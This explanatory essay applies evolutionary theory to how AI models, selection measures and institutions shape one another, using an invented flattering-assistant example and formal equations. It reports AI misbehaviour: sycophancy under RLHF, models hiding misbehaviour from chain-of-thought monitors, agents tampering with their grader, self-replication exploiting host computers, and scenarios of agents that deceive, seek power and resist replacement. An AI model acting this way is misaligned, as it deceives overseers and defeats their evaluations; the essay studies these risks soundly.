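# How deployed AI models, the measures used to choose them and the institutions around them change one another

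## The three parts: deployed models, the measures that rank them and the rules around them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models release them in many versions. They keep some in service, withdraw others, and make new models from the ones they kept, either by training them a little further (fine-tuning) or by training a new model to imitate an older one's answers (distillation). Each of these choices tends to depend on a number, such as a user rating, a sales figure, a safety-test result or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The chosen models then affect what people expect of AI, which tests they trust and what laws they ask for, so the next choice happens under somewhat different conditions. Much of the mathematics for studying this process comes from evolutionary biology but does not depend on genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary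 Game Theory* (2002) explains that social scientists use it to study changes in beliefs and norms. Researchers have recently applied it to AI models.

In an invented example, a company releases two versions of an assistant that helps people write business plans. One tells users plainly when a plan has a flaw, while the other praises the plan and mentions the flaw late or not at all. Users rate each conversation. Every month, the company sends more traffic to the version with the higher average rating and trains its next release on that version's conversations. Users generally like praise, so the flattering version gets the higher ratings. Some months later, some of its users have borrowed money for plans that were never going to work. They complain, newspapers report the complaints, and a regulator requires companies to test assistants for flattery before release, so the company can no longer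 rely on ratings alone.

Each of the two assistants is a *variant*, a version of an AI model or behaviour that differs from others in a trait its copies or successors can inherit. The trait here is candour. The *deployed population* is the set of all variants in use at a given time, each counted by its share of use or computing power. Counting names would mislead, since a company may list twenty models when one handles nearly every conversation. Lo and Zhao (2026) count similarly in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Their unit is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several units. Models or running copies that share inherited weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data or a training recipe form a *lineage*.

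*Fitness* is the rate at which people or systems copy a variant, keep it in use or build on it, regardless of its merit. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a formal treatment of AI inside organisations, distinguishes an AI system's performance from its fitness and examines how the two vary together. They often rise together, because an organisation uses its better systems for more tasks and gives them more computing power and more frequent updates. But a system can also perform well and have low fitness, because managers may be nervous about depending on a very successful system, or a very capable one may not suit the way the staff already work.

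The user rating is the company's *selection proxy*: the measured quantity by which it chooses variants, standing in for what it wants. The benefit or harm that a variant brings is its *true value*, which the proxy tracks imperfectly. How imperfectly can be put in figures. In a simulation, Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each AI model a set of "beliefs", and each belief carries two numbers, its contribution to a test score and its real effect on the world. If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero and their correlation is ρ, the fraction of beliefs that raise the score while doing harm is

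1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

With no correlation, that is a quarter of all beliefs. At ρ = 0.5 it is a sixth, and at ρ = 0.8 it is still about a tenth. These are the proportions before any selection.

A *selector* is any person, organisation or system that applies the proxy. The company is a selector when it moves traffic, and users, corporate buyers, outside evaluators, regulators and other AI systems can be selectors too. *Selection strength* is how much a given difference in score changes a variant's rate of copying. It would be weak if the company shifted one user in a hundred to the better-rated assistant, and very strong if it shut the other one down the same week. An *institution* is a lasting rule or organisation that limits which variants companies may deploy or which proxies they may use. The regulator and its flattery rule are both institutions, and a release policy that the company wrote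 for itself would be one too.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In the example, ratings may have been a fair guide to usefulness until the company began selecting its assistants for high ratings.

### What selection requires

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard short statement of Darwin's argument. A population evolves by selection when its individuals differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential copying), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Lewontin added that these conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it could be culture as well as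 genes. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. In the same way, both assistants could be gaining users while one of them loses share.

The invented company meets all three conditions. Its assistants differ in candour, its traffic follows the ratings, and a release trained on the flattering version's conversations picks up some of the flattery. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI in general meets the conditions too. He interprets inheritance broadly to include models trained from scratch, which resemble their predecessors because developers reuse designs, datasets and training environments that worked. He also observes that a product can spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't.

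None of this requires the flattering assistant to intend to reproduce or to want anything, including more users. The company copies the assistant for its own reasons, and the flattery is copied with it. Lo and Zhao make the same point about AI systems in general, whose behaviour can become more common simply because it leads to more replication. Whether this counts as natural selection in the biologist's sense is disputed.

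Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's list, and two of them bear on AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes variants that are equally fit by a simple count of offspring but breed at different speeds, so the faster breeder takes over. AI companies update some products monthly and others yearly, which is a reason to define fitness as a rate. The other gap concerns how the conditions combine. Suppose that flattering assistants tend to have more successors than candid ones, and that successors tend to resemble their predecessors. Flattery still may not spread, because the most widely copied flatterers may be the ones whose makers retrain them to be candid, while the flatterers that pass their habit on intact have few successors. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces these two conditions with a single one, that variants with more successors must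 tend to have successors with more of the trait.

Variation also comes in degrees. A companion study to *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) collected probability forecasts from three major language models, made by different companies, on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, so the three may amount to rather fewer than three variants, at least in the errors they make.

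When the conditions hold, the *replicator equation*, published by Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker in 1978, describes how shares change. A variant's share grows when its fitness is above the population's average fitness, weighted by share, and shrinks when it is below. The speed is proportional to both the gap and the variant's current share. In discrete steps, a variant's next share is its current share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness.

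As the flattering assistant spreads, it raises average fitness towards its own, so its lead over the average shrinks and its proportional growth slows. With two variants and a constant difference in fitness, the shares change fastest when each variant has half the population and slowly when either is rare. A variant with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation only redistributes shares among existing variants. New variants have to enter from outside the equation, through fresh training or somebody's new idea. The equation also has no term for true value, so true value can affect the outcome only through fitness.

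### How the three parts act on one another

The replicator equation takes fitness as given. In the story of the two assistants, fitness came at first from the ratings alone and later from the ratings and a rule, which each have their own causes.

Measures most familiarly influence deployed models through ratings, which steer traffic and training data so that the better-rated variant spreads. Deployed models also change the measures, though this gets less attention. People who have spent a year with a flattering assistant may come to hear ordinary candour as rudeness and mark it down, which would change what a rating measures. Test designers also replace questions once every model can answer them, and AI systems take part in the judging. *Universal statistical signatures* treats researchers as the environment in which AI designs survive or die out, with their choice of benchmarks and their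 peer review as the selection pressure. It points out that these researchers increasingly work with AI assistance and may converge on the designs that AI systems are best able to evaluate. That convergence is a conjecture, but if it happened, deployed models would shape the measures that rank them without anyone deciding that they should.

Rules act on both the deployed models and the proxy used to rank them. A ban removes a variant whatever its rating. A compulsory flattery test removes no variants at first, but it changes the proxy by adding a second score that the company cannot ignore. A company can respond to a ban only by withdrawing the variant, but it can respond to a test either by making a better assistant or by making one that only scores better on the test.

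The population affects the rules when its variants do harm and people complain. But an assistant with millions of contented users also gives its maker money and allies to oppose a rule. The proxy affects the rules too, though less visibly. Regulators can most easily set a threshold for something people already measure, so the available tests tend to shape what the law can demand. A proxy can also delay a rule. In the example, the ratings were excellent for months, so anyone who looked only at them had no reason to worry.

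These influences work at different speeds. A company can redirect traffic in an afternoon. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year. Legislation often takes longer, so a rule may come after the variants that prompted it have gone out of use.

### A fixed proxy and a coupled one

In a mathematical model with a fixed proxy, the way variants are scored never changes. If users prefer flattery by a certain margin on the first day, they always prefer it by that margin, and under the replicator equation the flattering assistant's share of the population approaches 100%. We can therefore tell at the start which variant will win.

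A variant's fitness can change even when the way of scoring is fixed. *Density games* describes constant selection as a special case and contrasts it with evolutionary game theory, in which a variant's success depends on how common the others are. The usual example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females: the rarer sex has more grandchildren on average, so any imbalance corrects itself. Flattery might work like this if it pleased people only while it was unusual. Even so, anyone who knew the variants' current shares could calculate the fitness of each.

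In a *coupled* model, two or more quantities each alter how the others change, so the proxy needs its own equation alongside the one for the population. *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes* (2026) gives a general version from theoretical work on evolution. One equation governs how a population spreads over the possible traits, and another governs how the rewards for those traits change in response. When a single parameter is above 1, the environment responds more strongly to the population than the population does to the environment, and below 1 the reverse holds. By changing the rewards, the population can start to evolve in a particular direction even when every trait starts out equally rewarded. For the two assistants, this would mean that users who began with no preference could end up with a strong one, formed by whichever assistant they encountered more often.

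Coupling can also keep any one strategy from winning permanently. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) models a population of cooperators, who restore a shared resource, and defectors, who run it down. When the resource is plentiful, defectors do better, so they spread and deplete it. Under some payoffs, cooperators do better once the resource is depleted, so they spread and rebuild it. Defectors then spread again. A fixed-proxy model with constant fitness cannot produce this cycle.

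In the simpler levels of Eicher's simulation, neither the test nor the evaluator's ability to tell good beliefs from harmful ones changes. In the last level, the evaluator can improve, and the test can drop redundant questions and add new ones, for instance targeting beliefs that have become common among successful models.

### Theory, simulation and observation

The replicator equation and the coupled models are formal theory. Their results hold wherever their assumptions hold, but no derivation can show whether AI development satisfies those assumptions. Lo and Zhao's model, which is also formal theory, links the growth of AI lineages to human responses and human growth to AI behaviour. Lo and Zhao describe the human half as a reduced form, meaning that it includes the effect of AI on human numbers without modelling how that effect comes about. Biology has also had more theory than evidence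 in this area. Lewontin complained in 1970 that theories of selection on units other than the individual organism were superabundant, while direct verification was almost completely absent.

Eicher's work is a simulation in which the "models" are lists of beliefs drawn from a distribution. He ran each setting 50 times with different random numbers. The runs show what follows from a given way of testing and copying, under rules he chose.

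Studies so far have observed only single links between the three parts, mainly the effect of a proxy measure on model behaviour. Eicher cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that assistants trained on human feedback systematically favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which models' behaviour threatened the reliability of the measurement itself. In experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept misbehaving but their reasoning no longer showed it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.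 Both cases show how models behaved under test, but not whether the models that behaved this way went on to gain a larger share of use.

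## How AI models and their traits get copied

A behaviour that shows up in a test can spread only if something copies it. Animals pass on their genes mainly from parent to offspring, but an AI model's traits can spread by at least six routes. Companies run more copies of the same weights, and developers fine-tune or merge open models. Developers also distil one model into another, train on text that other models wrote, and reuse recipes and prompts. A product's revenue can also pay for its successor. These routes range from copying a whole model to passing on very little of it.

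### Copies, fine-tunes and merges

The most faithful way to copy a model is to start another running copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Whoever pays for the computing power decides how many copies run. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution by natural selection needs copying that is faithful but not perfect. They class most computer viruses as a marginal case because some spread more than others but nothing makes them vary. Running copies of a model are similar, since starting more of them creates no new variant. Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because companies often give each product its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation begins.

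Fine-tuning does create new variants. In a common and cheap form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small correction to add to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the rule for each table of weights W₀ as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, sets how thin the tables are. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the parent contributes about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The child therefore inherits nearly everything if we count weights, but a correction of that size can still change its manners completely. In full fine-tuning, the developer lets every weight move.

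Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the child has several parents. In both fine-tuning and merging, a downstream developer selects each parent from the available models, perhaps because it scored well, was popular or was small enough to run.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Many of these developers publish their work on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models there to draw family trees, based on the parents that developers declared. One tree starts from a language model by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model's eighteen children are five fine-tunes and thirteen quantisations, which are compressed copies that store each number less precisely. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes,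 have children. Some lines of descent elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

How much people use a model and how often they build on it are separate parts of its fitness. In the records, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short labels that record details such as a model's task, licence and languages. Models from the same family had more similar labels than models drawn at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose 85% of children keep some label of their parent's and the rest change it at random. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time, while two siblings both keep the label only 72% of the time. If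 instead 80% of children swap the label for the same new one and the rest keep it, a child matches its parent 20% of the time and two siblings match each other 68% of the time. The changes on Hugging Face look more like the second case, in which developers who start from the same parent tend to make similar changes.

Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of AI models in which one model, the child, was derived from the other, its parent. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of pairs. When they arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, 84% of the changes went in the same direction, generally from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include the agreement, but children of Gemma models that changed licence most often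 took one of two permissive licences without that condition. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a shift towards listing only English. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and for roughly 30% of derived models it included a phrase marking it as automatically generated.

These findings cover labels such as a model's licence, but not behaviour such as flattery, which a model can inherit or lose independently of its labels. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from developers' software filling in the same fields for all of them, although the pattern held when the comparison used the text of the documentation instead. A change between parent and child also isn't enough to show selection. English-only models could become more common because developers keep making them from multilingual ones, even if the English-only models have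 no more descendants than other models.

### Traits that pass through training data

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, without copying the teacher's weights. The student inherits the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of question that somebody chose to ask. Whoever picks the teacher and filters its answers selects which traits are passed on. The student can belong to a different company, so traits can pass between model lineages as well as within them. A model can also be trained on other models' outputs without anyone choosing a teacher. A developer who gathers text from the web collects whatever AI writing people have posted there, and a widely used model has probably contributed more of it.

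Filtering the data used for distillation may not stop a trait from passing to the student. A model trained only on the flattering assistant's arithmetic might still learn to flatter. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It occurred when the teacher and student shared a base model (the general-purpose model from which developers make more specialised ones), but generally not when their base models differed.

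Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment, mainly on two small open models, and found the effect fragile. It depended on the rank of the LoRA correction. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins was never passed on. The effect disappeared in full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the student named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT, it named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, its real name.

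The title of their paper calls the effect an artefact of LoRA, but it is still relevant to inheritance because many developers fine-tune with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The need for a shared base model probably matters more in practice, because it largely confines the hidden channel to a single lineage, such as a company's own series of models built on one base. A model trained on a rival company's outputs would still pick up traits that are visible in the text, including flattery if the training conversations contain it.

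### Recipes, prompts and revenue

Developers also copy ideas. A rival may learn a training recipe from a published paper or from an employee who changes jobs. The recipe usually arrives with parts missing, and the engineers who adopt it decide which parts to keep. Boudry and Friederich call this passing of traits between contemporaries *horizontal transmission* and expect it to be especially common in AI because some companies publish their models openly.

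Prompts are text, so they can be copied exactly, but their effect depends on the model that receives them. Some agents can now rewrite their own prompts. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites a system that revises its prompt, skills and memory in the middle of a task. If its operator copies the revised files to a thousand other agents, they all start with what the first one learned.

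Biologists associate the inheritance of acquired traits with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who put it at the centre of his theory before Darwin. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out how much difference it makes. In their model, the members of a lineage choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds. The first succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, because a lineage that always takes one action dies out as soon as the other succeeds. At any other f, the expected loss of logarithmic growth per generation is

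p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.19, so the lineage grows about 17.5% less in a typical generation than one with the best behaviour. When inherited behaviour is fixed, the population improves only as the better lineage outgrows the other. If the better lineage starts as one individual in a thousand, it needs about 36 generations to reach half the population, and if it starts as one in a million, about 72. When individuals learn and pass on what they learned, the speed of improvement no longer depends on how rare the better lineage was, because every lineage moves towards the best behaviour directly. This assumes that they learn the right lesson, since a fine-tuning run that teaches a whole product line to flatter would spread flattery just as fast.

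Revenue is the loosest link between an assistant and its successor. Customers pay for one assistant, and the company spends the money on the next. Customers and investors act as selectors, but the money itself doesn't transmit traits. The successor may inherit the old assistant's manners if the company reuses its conversations or training recipe. But if the company uses the income from a flattering assistant to train a candid one from scratch, the company has grown without passing on the flattery, so the case fails Okasha's condition.

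### What selection acts on

Because models and their traits can be copied by so many routes, it is unclear whether we should count individual models, lineages or behaviours. Suppose the company in the example retires its flattering assistant after distilling it into a smaller one, and a competitor has trained on conversations with it that users posted online. The original model's share is now zero, but its lineage survives in the smaller model, and the flattery may be more common than ever because it now occurs at two companies. Any of the three can serve as the unit of selection, and one can decline while another spreads.

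The behavioural selection model, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses an even smaller unit, a pattern of computation inside an AI model that influences the model's behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high-scoring behaviour and weakens others. A pattern gains more influence if developers deploy the model containing it and use that model for more of the world's work.

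Both stages act on behaviour, so they cannot distinguish between patterns that produce the same behaviour. A model might give good answers because it aims to help the user, because it aims at a high score, or because good answers keep it in service. As long as these three patterns produce the same answers, they earn the same scores. Which one a model ends up with depends on how readily training produces each, and on whether developers test a situation in which the patterns would lead to different behaviour. Redwood's model is a way of reasoning about such cases and does not measure how common each pattern is.

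In biology, Richard Dawkins treated genes as the unit of selection because an animal lasts one generation and its genes can last thousands. Boudry and Friederich accept this view but think it adds little when people do the selecting. For example, breeders' fondness for floppy ears already explains a cocker spaniel's ears, so there is little need to describe its genes as manipulating breeders into copying them. By the same reasoning, treating a behaviour as the unit is most useful for traits that nobody meant to select. Flattery is a good candidate, since the company was selecting for ratings.

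### Competition, domestication and open ecosystems

Hendrycks thinks that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and resist replacement, traits he sums up as selfishness. In his story, companies hand work to AI agents because the agents are cheaper. After months without a mistake, the companies remove the human checks to save money. Some companies give their agents looser limits than others. A strict company might forbid its agent to break the law, while a less strict one only tells its agent to avoid getting caught. The agent with looser limits has more options, so it does better on average, and rivals copy it or lose business. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because less careful ones will outcompete it. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and far from certain, but more realistic than one in which a single well-meaning company shapes all advanced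 AI.

Whether rule-breaking spreads among AI agents depends on how much it helps them compete and how often developers withdraw the agents that do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that under competition rule-breaking raises an agent's rate of copying by 5%, and that developers withdraw a fraction d of the rule-breakers in each generation. The rule-breakers' relative fitness is then 1.05 × (1 − d), so their share of the population shrinks if developers withdraw more than about 4.8% of them per generation and grows if developers withdraw fewer.

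Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but say that these conditions are too weak to show that AI will become selfish. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from the aggressive ones. They argue that selfishness in nature comes from *blind* selection, in which no one with foresight decides who reproduces. Biologists usually define domestication by whether humans control reproduction, and AI systems meet that definition because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. On their view, domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

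They consider the objection that a capable AI might work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness from them. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection cannot have made it selfish. To count as Darwinian, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair point about how the trait originates, but it is less reassuring about how the trait spreads, since the second and third patterns in the Redwood example could arise by accident in training and survive every later round of selection based on behaviour.

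Darwin described a case between natural selection and deliberate breeding, which he called unconscious selection. People keep their favourite animals without planning to change the breed, and it changes anyway. Similarly, a company that promotes whichever assistant gets better ratings fully controls which models are copied, but it still gets a trait it didn't choose.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI variants compete, recombine and spread with little oversight, and whatever helps them persist becomes more common. Boudry argued in a commentary that they overstated how close the ecosystem scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they respond that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge only by outward behaviour and will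 miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 100 million real ones will contain about a hundred failures.

They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, though the ability could lead to the ecosystem scenario. The rest of their case is precautionary. They would regulate before the evidence is in because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. That may be sound advice, but it isn't evidence of which scenario we are in.

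The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich argue that it mixes lines of descent and so weakens natural selection on AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares it to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from unrelated lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. The disagreement mostly goes away once we specify the unit of selection. Horizontal transmission makes lineages harder to tell apart, which weakens selection among them, but it can also help a useful gene or behaviour spread faster.

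### Telling the regimes apart

Rana and Singh propose assessing each AI system for five properties that together make up a working evolutionary loop: it starts new instances on its own; keeps prompts, memories or weights in a form that later instances inherit; varies what they inherit; faces pressure that favours certain versions; and has access to outside resources such as cloud computing. They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tool libraries and merges. A system with all five properties may still be evolving under human control, because the pressure could be a company's own benchmark. If a system can't start new instances on its own, a person has to start each one and can decline to do so.

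Three other observations would help distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. The first is the share of running copies that no accountable person authorised, which should be near zero under breeding. The second is what happens to a variant's traits after its developer withdraws it. Under breeding they should become less common, whereas in an ecosystem they would persist in copies and derivatives elsewhere. The third is which traits become more common over many generations. Breeding is working if these are the traits that selectors say they want. If they are traits that help a variant get copied whatever anyone wants, such as resistance to deletion, then the breeders no longer control selection, even if people still do the copying.

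The little evidence available suggests that the way large companies develop their own products resembles breeding, some of it unconscious. Hugging Face fits neither scenario well, because a person decides on each fine-tune but no one directs the overall process. The drift in licences there suggests that the original developer's conditions are often lost in copying. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". It is already too late for that with open models, because developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

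## How a change of proxy changes which variants spread

Where people still decide which AI models to copy, they use some proxy, and changing the proxy can change which variant spreads. For example, suppose users of the invented company's two assistants give the candid one an approval score of 0.5 and the flattering one 0.7, while an auditor who checks their answers for accuracy scores the candid one 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. These scores are made up for illustration.

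The company combines the two scores, giving the audit a weight q and approval a weight 1 − q. The candid assistant then scores 0.5 + 0.3q and the flattering one 0.7 − 0.3q, so the flattering assistant's lead on the proxy is

0.2 − 0.6q.

It leads only if q is below one third. At the end of each round, perhaps a month, the company shifts traffic towards whichever assistant scores higher. Each round multiplies the flattering assistant's odds (its share of traffic divided by the candid one's) by exp(5 × lead), where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the replicator equation in discrete steps, with each assistant's fitness equal to exp(5 × its score).

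Suppose the flattering assistant starts with 10% of the traffic. If the company looks only at approval (q = 0), its odds grow 2.7-fold every round, and after five rounds it has about 94% of the traffic. If the company gives the audit half the weight (q = 0.5), its odds shrink by 39% every round, and after five rounds it has about 0.9%. The assistants, the users and the starting shares are the same in both cases.

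In the approval-only case, average approval rises from 0.52 to 0.69 while average accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.42.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a general formula for such changes in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is a variant's value for some trait, such as accuracy, and z̄ is the average of z over the deployed population. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. A variant's relative fitness, w, is its next share divided by its current share, so w averages one. Δz is the trait value of a variant's successors minus the variant's own. Cov is the covariance across variants and E is the average across them, both weighted by current share. Cov(w, z) is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to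 have higher fitness. Gardner calls Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(w Δz) the transmission term.

In the first approval-only round, the flattering assistant goes from 10% to 23.2% of the traffic, so its w is 2.32. The candid one goes from 90% to 76.8%, so its w is 0.85. The less accurate assistant has the higher fitness, so the covariance between fitness and accuracy is negative, at −0.053. Average accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.707. If both assistants pass on their accuracy unchanged, Δz is zero and selection accounts for the whole fall.

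When z stands for true value, selection raises its average only if true value and fitness covary positively among the variants in use. So a proxy might track true value well across all the assistants anyone could build and still fail for the few a company is choosing between. The example treats audited accuracy as the true value, but a real audit would be another proxy with its own errors.

Imperfect inheritance can reverse the fall in average accuracy. Suppose the company retrains the flattering assistant's successors so that their accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The transmission term is then 0.1 × 2.32 × 0.3, or about 0.070, which outweighs the −0.053 from selection. Average accuracy rises by 0.017 even though users are moving to the flattering assistant. The transmission term can also be negative. If every new release loses a little accuracy because its training data are getting worse,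 the average falls even without selection.

The equation follows from the definitions of its symbols, so it always holds, but by itself it predicts nothing. Gardner reports that Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it makes no forecast but defends it as a general definition of selection. An AI company could apply it to records of shares, successors and test scores to work out how much of a decline in accuracy came from moving users between assistants and how much came from retraining. The two causes need different remedies.

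### What the proxy measures and how strongly it selects

The example uses a selection strength of 5. The table shows the flattering assistant's share after five rounds, starting from 10%, for other selection strengths and audit weights.

| Audit weight q | Flattering assistant's lead | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 14% | 45% | 86% |
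| 1/3 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 6% | 0.9% | 0.07% |

Whether flattery spreads depends on the audit weight, while the strength of the company's reaction to approval ratings affects only the speed. A company that worries about its approval ratings and so reacts to them more cautiously, at strength 1, still reaches 94% flattery, but it takes 25 rounds instead of five.

The same mathematics applies to training a single model. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives many learning algorithms from the Price equation, including ones that adjust one model instead of choosing among several. For a language model, the population can be its possible answers to a question, with each answer's probability as its share.

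Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study flattery this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which then scores the assistant's answers. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β plays the role of the 5 in the two-assistant example. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with users' mistakes becomes more common exactly when agreeing covaries positively with this multiplier.

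They also measured the covariance's likely direction. They used many factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Next, they strengthened selection by having a model write more answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Because the questions were designed to contain a mistake, the 30–40% is not an estimate of how often rewards favour flattery in ordinary use.

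Stronger selection can change which type of answer spreads when rewards vary within a type. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers have 0.3 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, have 1.0. Agreeing answers have the lower average reward, 0.37. At a selection strength of β = 1, their average multiplier is 1.49, against 1.65 for correcting answers, so agreement becomes rarer. At β = 5, the multipliers are 18.9 for agreeing answers and 12.2 for correcting ones, so agreement spreads, because the charming tenth now accounts for most of the agreeing answers' average. These figures are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. A proxy that looks safe under weak selection may therefore need checking again before a company selects more strongly on it.

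Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on agreeing answers just large enough to cancel their advantage. In the approval-only version of the two-assistant example, the penalty would be 0.2, equal to the flattering assistant's lead. It changes what the proxy measures but not the strength of selection. Applying it requires reliably detecting agreement with a mistake, which is difficult when the assistant only goes along with a user's framing. They did not test their version in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery.

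### Traits that come along with the chosen one

A company rarely selects for one trait alone, even if its proxy measures only one. Animal and plant breeders have long dealt with this problem. For a single trait, their standard prediction is the *breeder's equation*,

Δz̄ = h²S.

The selection differential S is the average trait value of the parents the breeder keeps minus the average for the whole population. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variance that parents pass on to their offspring. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 1,000 kg more milk than average and h² is 0.3, the equation predicts that their daughters will give 300 kg more than average.

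Russell Lande extended the equation to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Δz̄ is now a list of changes, one for each trait. In *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, G is a table with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. β is the selection gradient, a list of how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. It is unrelated to the β in RLHF. The change in a trait is therefore its variance times its gradient, plus its covariance with each other trait times that other trait's gradient. Anyone who has measured G and β beforehand can use the equation to forecast these changes, provided that inheritance works as the equation assumes.

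Changing the proxy can reverse the direction in which a trait changes, even if neither proxy measures that trait. Suppose that an assistant's readiness to admit that it doesn't know something has an inherited covariance of −0.3 with a pleasing tone and +0.2 with factual accuracy, in invented units. A proxy that rewards only tone, with a gradient of 1, lowers this readiness by 0.3 per round, while one that rewards only accuracy, with the same gradient, raises it by 0.2. In AI models, such covariances could arise because the same training examples teach both traits.

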